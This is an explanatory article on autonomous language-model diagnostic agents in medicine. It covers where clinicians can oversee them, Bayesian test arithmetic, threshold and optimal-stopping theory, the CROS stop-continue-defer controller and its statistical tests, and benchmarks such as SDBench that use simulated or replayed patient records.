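# Autonomous diagnostic agents in medicine and how far clinicians can oversee them

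## How a diagnostic agent works and where a clinician can step in

Doctors usually diagnose a patient in steps. They listen, form a few guesses, ask questions, order a test and revise the guesses when the result comes back. A *diagnostic agent* is software that follows the same steps, using a language model to choose questions and tests in turn, read the answers and reach a diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, the system in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), has one model play a panel of five doctors. Another agent, MIRA, takes a history by chat and, according to Nature Asia, can choose from more than 85,000 options when it orders tests.

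Overseeing a diagnostic agent means that a clinician can see what it is doing and still change the outcome. This was fairly simple with older decision-support software, which gave a single output, such as a risk score or an alert, that the clinician accepted or rejected. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, an opinion piece without its own data, Dinc and Ardic (2026) point out that an agent starts a chain of actions that can run for hours or days, with intermediate results shaping later steps. A clinician can step in at several points in that chain, but has less left to change at the later ones.

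### The loop

An *episode* is one patient case from first complaint to final diagnosis or hand-over. It runs like this:

1. The agent receives the first complaint, usually with the patient's age and a line or two of history.
2. It draws up a *differential diagnosis*, the ranked list of diseases that could explain the findings so far.
3. It picks the next question or test, ideally one whose answer would separate the leading candidates.
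4. The result comes back from the patient, the laboratory or the scanner. In a simulation it comes from a *gatekeeper*, a program that holds the case file and releases a finding only when the agent asks for it.
5. The agent revises the differential.
6. It returns to step 3, or stops and names a diagnosis, or defers. *Deferral* means ending the episode by handing the case to a clinician instead of giving a diagnosis.

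The *stopping rule* determines at step 6 whether another test is necessary. It can be a confidence threshold or a cap on the number of turns. It can also be implicit, in which case the agent stops whenever the model writes down a diagnosis.

*MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop formally. At turn t, the agent has the evidence oₜ, which is the initial presentation plus every result so far. From this it forms a ranked differential bₜ, which approximates the probability of each disease given oₜ, and selects a set of tests aₜ. The results rₜ are then added to the evidence, so oₜ₊₁ is oₜ plus rₜ. This matters for oversight because rₜ contains results only for the tests in aₜ, so even the final evidence lacks the result of any test the agent never ordered.

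An episode in this set-up ends when the agent gives a diagnosis or reaches the turn limit. Nori and colleagues likewise give the agent three actions: ask a question, order a test, or commit once to a diagnosis. Neither scheme lets the agent hand the case to a doctor, so a designer has to add that option.

Most evaluations of medical language models have used a different task, in which the model receives a complete case summary, including the examination, laboratory values and scans, and answers once. Someone has already decided which tests were worth doing. Nori and colleagues warn that this format can overstate a model's competence and hide its tendency to order tests indiscriminately or fix on an early hypothesis. Checking the answer is also different, because an agent puts together the file behind its own answer, while a one-shot model is given a summary that the checker can read and work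 through afresh.

The agent can fail at every stage of the loop. Hsu and colleagues examined 222 cases worked through by the medical model MedGemma, 155 of them with errors, and described three kinds of failure. The model ordered tests with no clear link to its stated hypotheses. It kept its first diagnosis despite contrary results, or jumped between unrelated diagnoses. Over long episodes, it lost track of what it had ordered and what the results were. A clinician could spot a pointless test from the order alone. They could spot a bad revision only if the system logs the differential after each result, and could tell that the model had lost track only by following the whole episode.

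In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran their system, Decision2Care, on *replayed records*, which are past patients' hospital records that a program reveals piece by piece as the agent asks for them. In one case where the loop worked, the patient had pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after surgeons had removed the gallbladder. On the history alone, Decision2Care ranked an inflamed gallbladder first, at 0.89, even though the patient no longer had one. Pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, stood at 0.05. It rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after a CT scan of the chest. Embolism was the correct diagnosis, and the agent would have missed it if it had stopped after the history.

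Decision2Care produces these numbers by having a model score every option on a menu, whereas other agents write out their reasoning as text. Bao and colleagues tested the system's confidence as a way of ranking cases, but did not establish whether a score of 0.96 means being right 96 times in 100.

### What one test does to a probability

The arithmetic behind step 5 is simple, as this example with an invented patient, test and numbers shows. A 55-year-old woman has sudden chest pain. Of people with her complaint and history, 10% have a certain dangerous disease, so her *pre-test probability* is 10%. The agent orders a first test with a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning it is positive in 90% of people who have the disease. Its *specificity* is also 90%, meaning it is negative in 90% of people who do not have the disease.

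Among 1,000 patients like her, 100 have the disease, and 90 of those test positive. Of the 900 without it, 10%, or another 90, also test positive. So half of the 180 people with a positive result have the disease, and her *post-test probability* after a positive test is 50%. Anyone who expected 90% has confused the proportion of sick people who test positive with the proportion of people with positive tests who are sick.

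A negative result would have been more informative. It occurs in 810 healthy people and 10 sick ones, so the probability of being sick after a negative result is 10 in 820, or about 1.2%.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), here 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. Her odds were 1 to 9 before the test and are 1 to 1, or 50%, after it. That 50% is the pre-test probability for the agent's next step, and it is too uncertain to stop investigating if the disease is dangerous.

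The agent's starting estimate matters as much as the test result. Suppose the woman's risk is 10% partly because she had an operation two weeks ago, but the agent never asked about recent surgery. It might then start from 2%. The same positive test would raise that estimate to only about 16%, because 18 of the 116 people who test positive are ill. The estimate is far too low because the agent missed a question when taking the history, even though the laboratory made no mistake.

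A language model is not guaranteed to follow this arithmetic. MAI-DxO instructs the model, in one of its five roles, to update probabilities this way after each finding, but this is less reliable than calculating them directly.

### Where a clinician can act

A clinician can step in at six points. These points differ in what the clinician can see and in what can no longer be undone.

| Point of oversight | What the clinician sees | What can no longer be undone |
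|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | A type of patient and a list of permitted actions, but no actual case | Nothing yet, though a badly drawn limit affects every later patient |
| Approval of each order | The proposed test and the evidence so far | Earlier tests, and the time an order spends waiting |
| Live monitoring | Questions, orders and results as they happen | Everything before the interruption |
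| Review of the finished case | The whole file and the proposed diagnosis | Tests performed and hours spent; a question never asked, if the patient is out of reach |
| Deferred cases | The file up to the hand-over | Tests and time before the hand-over |
| Later audit | Many episodes, often with the patients' outcomes | The whole episode, including any treatment |

*Limits.* Dinc and Ardic would limit which patients an agent may handle, what it may do alone and how risky its decisions may be. Looking up a laboratory result might need no permission, for instance, while a scan would. *ClinGuard* (2026), which includes a demonstration system for coordinating care, limits each permission to one kind of task, in one version of a care pathway, in one hospital unit. Decision2Care's model can score only the options on its menu, which prevents it from ordering a test that does not exist but also from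 ordering a useful one that the menu's author forgot. Current practice seems fairly restrictive. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study, practitioners described tight constraints even on documentation, and one of them said, "we don't like autonomy here".

A clinician can review and approve each order before it goes out. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey, includes a level for agents that draft orders and queue them for this review. This would be a good point to step in for the invented patient, because the clinician sees her chest pain and the proposed test, and can still ask her about operations.

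A clinician can approve a CT scan, but not every small step a diagnostic agent takes. Decision2Care, for example, answered an average of 233 small questions per case, in a median time of 2.2 seconds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which covers agents of all kinds, states that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends matching the checks to the risk and reversibility of each action. The number of approval requests still matters, because *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), also about agents in general, notes that review gets worse when requests come too often or under time pressure.

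Another limit of having clinicians approve orders is that they review only the tests the agent proposes. If the agent stops testing too early, no one reviews the tests it left out. To catch such omissions, the clinician would also have to approve the agent's decision to stop.

*Live monitoring.* Dinc and Ardic want software to flag unusual patterns during the episode, such as excessive activity or an unexplained departure from guidelines, and the operator console in ClinGuard has an emergency stop. The stop can prevent the next scan but can't undo the radiation exposure from the last one. The transcript of a language-model agent shows what it did, but Bao and colleagues caution that its written reasons may leave out the findings that actually led to the decision. Someone monitoring live therefore does better to follow the agent's orders and results than its stated reasons.

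*Review of the finished case.* In *asynchronous oversight*, a clinician reviews the agent's finished work before any of it goes to the patient as advice. Google's g-AMIE is built around this arrangement. The clinician does not have to be present during the consultation and can still change the diagnosis. However, the patient may have gone home by then. Someone would have to telephone to ask a missed question, and taking a missed blood sample would require another visit, which may be too late if the disease progresses quickly.

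*Deferred cases.* *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes triggers that halt an agent and call in a person, such as confidence below a threshold. Two measures of such a scheme are *coverage*, the share of cases the agent diagnoses itself, and *selective error*, the share of those diagnoses that are wrong. Bao and colleagues set a threshold at which Decision2Care kept 269 of 546 admissions and flagged the rest for a clinician. It diagnosed 265 of the 269 correctly, so coverage was 49.3% and selective error was 1.5%. The flagged cases included 67 of its 71 wrong diagnoses.

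That is a good result on old records, but any hospital that wanted to use the threshold would need to check it on its own patients. The remaining four errors are a problem because, under this scheme alone, no clinician would review them. For the cases that do reach a clinician, *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) lists what the reviewer needs: the relevant evidence, the proposed action, any remaining uncertainty, and the authority to pause, reject or resume the work.

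*Later audit.* Auditing a case afterwards helps future patients, and the auditor often knows what the patient turned out to have, which nobody knew during the episode. Dinc and Ardic propose that the log record which guidelines the agent consulted, which alternatives it rejected and when a human intervened. With Decision2Care, an auditor can also remove one result and rerun the case to see whether the diagnosis depended on it.

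### What is missing from the finished file

A reviewer at the end of an episode reads the evidence the agent chose to collect, and that choice depended on the diseases it was already considering. Suppose the agent never asks the woman with chest pain about recent surgery. Unaware of her operation, it settles on a strained muscle and orders no test for the dangerous disease. The file shows pain, a tender spot on the chest wall and a normal heart tracing. These findings are all true and fit a strained muscle, but the file doesn't show that the agent failed to ask about surgery.

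In one of the four confident errors in Bao and colleagues' study, the patient had pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, caused by gallstones. An ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, and the agent took that as the diagnosis. It never ordered the pancreatic enzyme blood tests that guidelines use to diagnose pancreatitis. When the researchers added the enzyme value to the file, the diagnosis was still wrong, but the agent's confidence fell to 0.62, below the 0.70 threshold, so the case would have gone to a clinician.

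They could add the enzyme value only because the hospital had measured it at the time. In a live episode run by the agent, there would have been no value to add. The test also matters for accuracy, which fell by 54 percentage points when the enzyme results were removed from the 37 pancreatitis cases where the agent had them.

A doctor who knows the work-up for upper abdominal pain will still look for the enzymes and notice that they are missing. But this requires the doctor to remember what should be in the file, which is harder than checking what is there, especially after an afternoon of reviewing files.

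*Premature closure* is settling on a diagnosis before the evidence supports it. Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, gives the general view that it is a cognitive bias that makes a clinician end the encounter before gathering the critical data. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, a randomised experiment, disputes that it is a bias. It attributes early closure to confidence in a first hypothesis, and traces the underlying problem to the misleading information that suggested that hypothesis. The experiment tested students rather than software, but if agents behave similarly, a clinician would do more good by stepping in near the start, when the first hypothesis forms, than at the end.

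*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. Premature closure keeps contrary evidence out of the file, and automation bias compounds the problem by making the reviewer less likely to look for that evidence.

A reviewer's performance depends on two rates. The *catch rate* is the share of the agent's wrong diagnoses that the reviewer corrects, and the *false-overturn rate* is the share of its right diagnoses that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 1,000 diagnoses and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer with a catch rate of 50% corrects 50 of them. If the same reviewer has a false-overturn rate of 5%, they also introduce 45 errors among the 900 right diagnoses. Five more patients then have the correct diagnosis than without the review.

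## Theory: when an agent should stop testing, and what can be guaranteed

After one positive test, the woman with chest pain had a 50% probability of the dangerous disease. Whether an agent should test her again depends on that probability, how much treatment would help her if she is ill, how much it would harm her if she is not, and how accurate and risky the next test is. Pauker and Kassirer turned these quantities into a rule for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), and an agent could follow the same rule.

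The rule has two cut-offs for the probability of disease. Below the *testing threshold*, the disease is too unlikely to justify testing or treatment. Above the *test-treatment threshold*, it is so likely that the doctor should treat without another test. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

### Deriving the two thresholds

Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. B is the benefit of treating someone who has it, H is the harm of treating someone who does not, and R is the risk of the test itself, all on one scale. If leaving the patient alone counts as zero, the other two options are worth:

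- Treat now: p × B − (1 − p) × H
- Test, and treat only if positive: p × sensitivity × B − (1 − p) × false-positive rate × H − R

*The threshold model revisited* starts from the same comparison, but gives a separate value to each of the four situations (treated or not, ill or not). B and H are differences between those values.

At the testing threshold, testing is worth exactly as much as doing nothing. Setting the second expression to zero and solving for p gives:

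Testing threshold = (false-positive rate × H + R) ÷ (false-positive rate × H + sensitivity × B)

At the test-treatment threshold, testing is worth exactly as much as treating now. Setting the two expressions equal gives:

Test-treatment threshold = (specificity × H − R) ÷ (specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B)

Suppose the woman's treatment has a harm of 3 and a benefit of 2. A confirmatory test has a sensitivity of 95%, a false-positive rate of 1% and a risk of 0.01. The testing threshold is then (0.03 + 0.01) ÷ (0.03 + 1.90), or about 2.1%. The test-treatment threshold is (2.97 − 0.01) ÷ (2.97 + 0.10), or about 96%. Her 50% probability of disease is well between the two thresholds, so the agent should order the test.

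Treating her at once would be worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so without a test it is better not to treat her, which is worth 0. Testing first is worth 0.95 − 0.015 − 0.01 = 0.925. The *value of a test* is its gain over the best choice available without it, here 0.925. A test whose result could not change the treatment would have no value, and the patient would still bear its risk.

The test's risk has little effect on the thresholds in this example. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* derives thresholds without it, and doing the same here would put the woman's thresholds at 1.6% and 97%. The harm and benefit of treatment matter much more. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how clinicians may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before they give chemotherapy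 for a suspicious lung lesion.

A clinician can check B, H and R before an agent sees any patient, but not p, which the agent estimates during the episode. Suppose the confirmatory test were the first one available. An agent that knows about the woman's recent operation starts with p at 10%, and the test is clearly worth doing. An agent that never asked about surgery might start at 2%, just below the testing threshold, and send her home despite applying the rule correctly.

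### More than one test

A real work-up has many possible tests, and each result changes the case for the next one. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, handle this with a standard recursion. Vₜ is the lowest expected loss still attainable at stage t, where loss includes both wrong decisions and the burden of testing:

Vₜ = the smaller of (expected loss from acting now) and (cost of the next test + expected Vₜ₊₁)

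The calculation works backwards from the last stage, where no tests remain and the loss is the one expected from acting on the final estimate. One stage earlier, the agent compares the expected loss from acting immediately with the expected loss from ordering the last test, including the burden of the test itself. It repeats this comparison for each earlier stage, back to the patient's first complaint. The agent should stop testing at the first stage where the expected loss from acting is no greater than the expected loss from continuing.

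In the woman's case, a positive confirmatory test raises the probability of disease from 50% to 99%, and the agent should treat. A negative result lowers it to 4.8%, which is still above the testing threshold of 2.1%. If the hospital has a second, equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first's, the agent should then order it. A second negative result would lower the probability to about 0.25%, and the agent could stop testing.

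Having that second test available raises the value of the first from 0.925 to 0.952. A rule that looks only one test ahead leaves out this gain, so it tends to stop early. Foo and Chang describe a shortcut of this kind for old records, which treats the next stage as the last, and call it conservative. The shortcut gives a conservative cost estimate, but it tends to give patients too few tests.

Foo and Chang tried the approach on four sets of old records, fitting a separate risk model to each stage of the work-up. In three of the four, they counted a missed disease as five times as bad as a false alarm. Without further testing, the treatment threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 17%, compared with 3 ÷ (3 + 2), or 60%, for the woman.

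In a dataset of 303 patients with suspected heart disease, the models' predictions improved with each stage of testing. The AUROC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.820 at rest, 0.861 after an exercise test and 0.898 after imaging (random guessing gives 0.5). The average loss from wrong decisions fell from 0.486 to 0.424 and then only to 0.416. When Foo and Chang added the burden of testing, the total was 0.486 at rest, 0.444 after the exercise test and 0.476 after imaging, so it was best to stop after the exercise test even though the model with imaging predicted better.

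Results differed elsewhere. For cells drawn from breast lumps, the best choice was to wait for the full analysis. For diabetes, it was to stop after blood sugar, weight and age, but the margin was small, with a total of 0.446 against 0.447 for the next stage. Continuing would have reduced the loss by 0.009 but added a testing penalty of 0.01. Foo and Chang chose that penalty as an illustration, and a penalty of 0.008 would have made continuing the better choice. Whoever sets the penalty therefore helps decide when the agent stops, and a hospital can set it in advance. The studies choose one stopping stage for a whole group of patients, whereas the recursion is meant for one patient at a time.

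Auditors can also use Foo and Chang's mathematics to check whether an agent updates its estimates properly. If it does, the average of the possible new probabilities, weighted by their likelihood, must equal the current one. For the woman, a 48% chance of moving to 99% and a 52% chance of moving to 4.8% average out at 50%. Foo and Chang test for this by grouping patients with similar estimates and averaging the next change within each group, which should be zero. An auditor could do the same with an agent's logs if the agent records a probability after every result. Estimates that rise on average after each test would show that the agent is counting some evidence twice or giving it too much weight.

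### How language-model agents choose tests and stop

Language-model agents usually lack the numbers this recursion needs, such as how often each test comes back positive in patients like this one. One way round the problem is to have the model make up plausible results. Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, do this in a system called ACTMED:

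1. The model estimates the probability of disease from what it has so far.
2. For each available test, it invents several results this patient might plausibly get.
3. It estimates the probability again for each invented result.
4. The system averages how far the estimate moved, adjusts for the test's cost and suggests the test with the highest score.
5. A clinician reviews the suggestion and carries out the test, and the loop repeats.

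Step 4 uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far the estimate moves. For a move from probability p to probability q, it is q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)). It is zero if nothing changes and grows as the new estimate moves away from the old one. At 50%, the woman's confirmatory test would score 0.57 on average, while a test with the same 90% sensitivity and specificity as her first would score 0.37. ACTMED would prefer the confirmatory test if the two cost the same.

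But a test can change the agent's belief a lot and still not be worth doing. Suppose the woman's treatment were almost harmless, with H at 0.02 instead of 3. The test-treatment threshold would drop to about 8%, so at a 50% probability of disease the agent should treat her without testing further. The confirmatory test would still score 0.57, because the score does not include harm or benefit.

ACTMED's stopping rule uses a fixed decision boundary of 50%, which treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. A designer would have to lower the boundary for a disease like malaria, where a missed case is worse than a false alarm. Under the rule, the agent orders another test only if the result is likely to move its estimate far enough towards the boundary. For example, if the estimate is 90% and the rule's adjustable margin is one half, the target is 70%, halfway back to the boundary.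 Moving from 90% to 70% has a divergence of 0.15, so the agent orders another test only if it expects a change of at least that size.

The method also depends on the invented results. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues compared laboratory values that GPT-4o invented with real ones from patients in diabetes, hepatitis C and kidney disease datasets, and found that the two distributions were close. This shows that the values are realistic across a group of patients, but the choice of test depends on how results differ between people who have the disease and people who don't, which is harder to get right.

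The other approach is to train the agent to decide when to stop testing. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system called LA-CDM on the records of patients with one of four abdominal diseases. One part of the system outputs the most likely disease and a confidence level. Another part uses both to either order a test or give a diagnosis. During training, the system received a reward for a correct final diagnosis and a penalty for each test in proportion to its price.

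The training also rewarded the system for stating its confidence accurately. When the system stated a confidence c, the reward was log(c) if its hypothesis was right and log(1 − c) if it was wrong. If the hypothesis is right with probability p, the expected reward is p × log(c) + (1 − p) × log(1 − c), which is highest when c equals p. A system that is right 60% of the time would therefore average a lower reward by stating 90% (−0.98, using natural logarithms) than by stating 60% (−0.67).

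This narrowed the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 6.9 to 3.7 percentage points. Mean accuracy over the four diseases rose from 64.5% to 81.3%, and the average cost of tests fell from $1,522 to $1,296 per patient. A model given every available result was right 92.8% of the time, at $3,793 per patient. The penalty for test costs saved about $130 per patient and lowered mean accuracy by one percentage point.

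The records contained only tests that the patients' doctors had ordered, so, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues acknowledge, the system can learn to leave out unnecessary tests but not to discover a better work-up. Its stopping rule is also implicit in the trained model. A clinician can read the confidence it reports, but there is no fixed confidence threshold at which it stops.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis*, trained a planner on the same collection of records to pick the next test. Old records show which tests patients had but not which order would have been best, so the researchers created their own training signal. They scored each possible test by how much its result raised the log probability that a second model, the diagnoser, gave to the correct disease. The planner learned to favour tests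 with high scores. Once trained, it has to choose tests using only the patient's findings, because the correct disease is not known at the bedside.

Their system reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with the 81.3% they report for LA-CDM. But a planner that chose at random between an examination, laboratory tests and imaging still reached 84.8% with the same diagnoser, so part of the advantage over LA-CDM comes from something other than the choice of tests. The two systems also use different base models.

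The system stops when the diagnoser outputs "yes" for whether it is confident, or when the system reaches the step limit. It stopped after one step in 318 of about 480 test cases. Accuracy was 93.2% for cases that ended after one step and 84.7% for those that took three, probably because harder cases ran longer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the yes-or-no signal is not a calibrated probability. The diagnoser also learned to produce this signal from complete records, but in use it works from incomplete ones.

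None of this tells a hospital how often an agent will be wrong when it decides for itself to stop.

### CROS: stop, continue or defer

In their preprint *Safe to Stop?*, Wu and Rus (2026) aim to cap that error rate. Their method, CROS, leaves the diagnostic agent unchanged and adds a separate controller. After each result, the agent proposes a diagnosis and a next test. The controller accepts the diagnosis, lets the agent continue with that test, or defers the case to a clinician, but it never picks a different test.

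The controller decides using a risk model that estimates the probability that the agent's current diagnosis is wrong. The model's inputs include the probability the agent gives to each disease, the gap between the top two probabilities, the number of steps so far and the share of tests that came back without a result. A stopping rule sets a risk limit and a maximum number of tests. One of the rules Wu and Rus selected accepts a diagnosis once its estimated risk is 0.3286 or lower, and defers if the risk is still higher after three tests.

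The aim is to find the cheapest rule with a selective error of at most 25% and coverage of at least 70%.

An agent could easily meet a limit on selective error alone by diagnosing a few obvious cases and deferring the rest, which would leave clinicians with nearly all the work. If only coverage were limited, it could meet the requirement by never deferring, however often it was wrong. Decision2Care's threshold would easily meet Wu and Rus's error limit but not their coverage limit, because it left about half the cases to clinicians.

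### Testing the limits on 367 patients

A rule can meet both limits in a sample by luck. To guard against this, Wu and Rus run two exact binomial tests on a *calibration set*, a group of patients kept apart from those used to build the rule. Of the 367 cases in this set, the CROS controller with the lowest cost diagnosed 280 itself (76.3% coverage) and got 51 of those wrong (18.2% selective error).

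*Error.* If the true selective error were 25%, the limit, an average of 70 out of 280 diagnoses would be wrong. The probability of seeing 51 or fewer errors would be 0.0043, which is the sum of the binomial probabilities from 0 to 51 for 280 trials with a 25% chance of error in each.

If the agent's true coverage were 70%, it would diagnose about 257 of the 367 cases on average. The probability that it would diagnose 280 or more would be 0.0044.

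A rule fails if it breaks either limit, so Wu and Rus take the larger of the two probabilities, 0.0044, which is far below the usual cut-off of 0.05. The same data give a 95% upper bound of 22.4% for selective error and a 95% lower bound of 72.4% for coverage.

Trying several rules requires a stricter cut-off, because one of them may pass by chance. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of rules. For twelve rules, the cut-off is 0.0042, which this controller would have narrowly missed. It passed because Wu and Rus had chosen it beforehand and tested it only once.

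If the conditions hold, the procedure has at most a 5% chance of approving a rule that breaks either limit. This is true even if the risk model is poor, because a poor model would produce rules that fail the tests. But the calibration patients must come from the same population as future ones, and the whole rule must be final before anyone looks at the correct diagnoses. Wu and Rus had already seen those diagnoses while developing the method, so they describe their results as exploratory and claim no guarantee from them.

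A limit of 25% is also very loose for diagnoses that no clinician reviews. To show in the same way that selective error is below 1%, a hospital would need 299 diagnoses in a row without a mistake.

### What CROS found

Wu and Rus used the emergency records of 1,834 patients with abdominal pain, covering nine possible diagnoses. For the agent, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, with an adapted version of the LA-CDM method and evaluated it on another 367 patients. The table gives costs in relative units, with a blood count at 1, a CT scan at 12 and handing a case to a clinician at 10.

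| Stopping rule | Selective error | Coverage | Cost per case | Tests per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose from the history alone | 28.3% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Always do all 12 tests | 34.3% | 100% | 51.9 | 12 |
| Agent's own stopping | 30.8% | 100% | 8.14 | 1.53 |
| Agent's own stopping, deferring when confidence is low | 23.2% | 77.4% | 10.40 | 1.53 |
| Lowest cost, with no limit on error | 20.2% | 85.0% | 1.50 | 0 |
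| CROS | 16.9% | 78.8% | 5.57 | 0.68 |

The agent was a poor judge of when to stop. Its stop score distinguished wrong diagnoses from right ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.552). The probability it gave its top diagnosis did better (0.715), and the separate risk model did better still (0.853). Removing the risk model's inputs about the course of the episode, such as the number of steps and missing results, made almost no difference (0.852), so the useful information was already in the probabilities the agent assigned to the nine diseases. A hospital that can see only an agent's final answer and its decision to stop would lose most of the warning that a diagnosis may be wrong.

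Selective error fell from 30.8% under the agent's own stopping to 16.9% with CROS, but this comparison favors CROS because the agent on its own never deferred. When it could also defer low-confidence cases, its error was 23.2% at about the same coverage. Slightly more than half the improvement therefore came from allowing deferral at all, and the rest from choosing better which cases to defer. Even with CROS, about 13 in every 100 patients received a wrong diagnosis that no clinician would have reviewed.

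The agent's error was 28.3% from the history alone, 27.5% after one test, 35.7% after eight and 34.3% after all twelve, so more tests eventually made it worse. In the theory behind the recursion, extra information costs money but never harms a decision-maker who uses it properly. A language model may not use it properly. In these records, between 62% and 79% of the tests requested at each step had no recorded result, and the model had to continue with a growing list of missing results. Wu and Rus do not conclude that testing harms patients, but a clinician can't make this agent safer simply by telling it to order more tests.

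CROS kept costs low mainly by ordering few tests, averaging fewer than one per patient. This was easier because 79 of the 367 histories contained the name or a synonym of one of the nine diseases. With those words removed, selective error was 18.4% and coverage was 77.0%. The savings also depend on the cost of a clinician's time. If a deferral cost more than about 22 units, nearly as much as two CT scans, letting the agent decide when to stop would be cheaper overall.

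The stopping rules were unstable too. Wu and Rus split the development patients in 20 new ways and rebuilt the risk model and the rules each time. The CROS controller in the table, which picks one of three rules at random for each patient, passed both tests in only 6 of the 20. In five it could not be built because no combination of rules met the targets. The simpler version with a single fixed rule passed in 15.

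### An average does not protect every patient

The guarantee applies to all patients taken together. Among the 367 evaluation patients, the agent made its own diagnosis for 85 people with appendicitis and got only three wrong. It got nine of 18 wrong for people with diverticulitis (inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall), nine of 27 for people with pancreatitis, and all ten for people with non-specific abdominal pain. Overall selective error was still only 16.3% because appendicitis was so common and easy for the agent to diagnose.

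A hospital could set a separate limit for each disease, but small groups make this hard to test. With a limit of 25%, an agent that makes no mistakes still needs at least 11 diagnoses to pass the error test at the 0.05 level. The agent made ten diagnoses in people with non-specific pain and eight in people with renal colic, so it could not have passed in either group. Wu and Rus recommend reporting such groups as unsupported rather than safe.

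The same figures show why the guarantee may not hold when the mix of patients changes. The evaluation set had 89 people with appendicitis and 17 with non-specific pain. If a clinic had these numbers reversed and the agent performed as before on each disease, its selective error would double to about 33%. Coverage would be about 71%, still above the limit, so a manager watching only the number of deferred cases would not notice the rise in error. The 33% is very rough because the figure for non-specific pain is based on only ten diagnoses, but the error would clearly increase.

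Other changes can have the same effect, even if the mix of diseases stays constant. A hospital might write its notes differently, use another laboratory or order scans in a different sequence. The risk model was trained on one hospital's records, where even whether a result appears depends on what the doctors there tended to order.

### What a valid confirmation needs

According to Wu and Rus, a proper test needs new patients, from a later period or another hospital, whose diagnoses nobody on the project has seen. Before opening the data, the researchers must finalize the agent, the risk model, the stopping rules, the costs, both limits, the number of patients and the order of the tests. They must also name any groups of patients they want to check separately. Clinicians who do not know the agent's output should establish the correct diagnoses, because those in old records can be wrong.

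The researchers then open the calibration data once. If no rule passes, they may not fall back on the one that came closest. Any later change requires another group of new patients. For a hospital, such changes would include an update to the underlying language model, since the test applies to the complete system.

Wu and Rus also propose a second experiment in which each agent chooses its own tests. In the CROS study, every stopping rule used the same sequence of tests, which made the comparison fair but left out the agent's choice of tests. An agent will sometimes choose a test the patient never had, and old records contain no result for it.

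## Tests on simulated patients and replayed hospital records

When an agent orders a test that the patient never had, the researchers running the evaluation have to decide what to return. Evaluations that replay hospital records usually return no result, as happened with most of the tests the agent requested in the CROS study. Microsoft's researchers instead invent a result in the simulation they use to evaluate MAI-DxO, although they first tried returning none.

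In early trials, Nori and colleagues found that doctors and models often asked for details missing from the case file. They also found that replying "Not Available" signalled that the original doctors had not pursued that line of investigation, which discouraged reasonable alternative work-ups. The gatekeeper therefore now makes up a finding that fits the rest of the case, without marking it as made up.

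Replayed records contain the same kind of hint, because a result is there only if a doctor at the time thought the test worth doing. *MIMIC-IV-Ext Clinical Decision Making* (Hager, Jungmann and Rueckert, 2024) is one collection of such records, covering abdominal diseases. The designer of an evaluation has to either accept the hint or invent results for tests that were never done, and both choices affect what the scores mean.

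Programs that choose tests one at a time are much older than language models. Nori and colleagues trace them to a 1968 system for kidney disease, followed by systems for pathology and trauma. These systems used probabilities, but they did not spread because it was too much work for experts to supply the figures linking each finding to each disease. Early evaluations of language models used simpler material, and AgentClinic, by Schmidgall and colleagues (2024), drew on multiple-choice picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

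### How SDBench turns a published case into an episode

Microsoft's simulation, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), uses much harder cases from the same journal. Nori and colleagues took 304 consecutive cases, published between 2017 and 2025, from the journal's clinicopathological conferences, where an expert reasons through a difficult case before learning the answer. The diagnoses range from common illnesses such as Covid pneumonia to a tumour that caused low blood sugar in a newborn.

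The agent starts with two or three sentences about the patient. In one case, it learns only that a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat, that the tissue around her tonsils is swollen and bleeding, and that antimicrobial drugs have not helped. It has to ask for everything else. Three separate programs, all using language models, run the simulation.

The *gatekeeper* has both the findings and the final diagnosis, and follows rules that physicians devised. It refuses vague requests and does not interpret results. The agent can get a finding that would settle the diagnosis only by ordering the exact test that shows it.

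The *judge* compares the agent's final diagnosis with the published one and grades it from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 counted as correct. A 5 means the two are clinically identical or the agent's is more specific. A 4 means the core disease is right but a secondary detail is missing or slightly wrong, so treatment would stay largely the same. A 3 means the general category is right but the error would change the work-up or the outlook.

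The cost estimator charges $300 for a doctor's visit, which covers any number of questions until the agent orders a test. It translates each order into American billing codes and looks them up in a 2023 price list from a large US health system. This works for more than 98% of orders, and a language model estimates a price for the rest.

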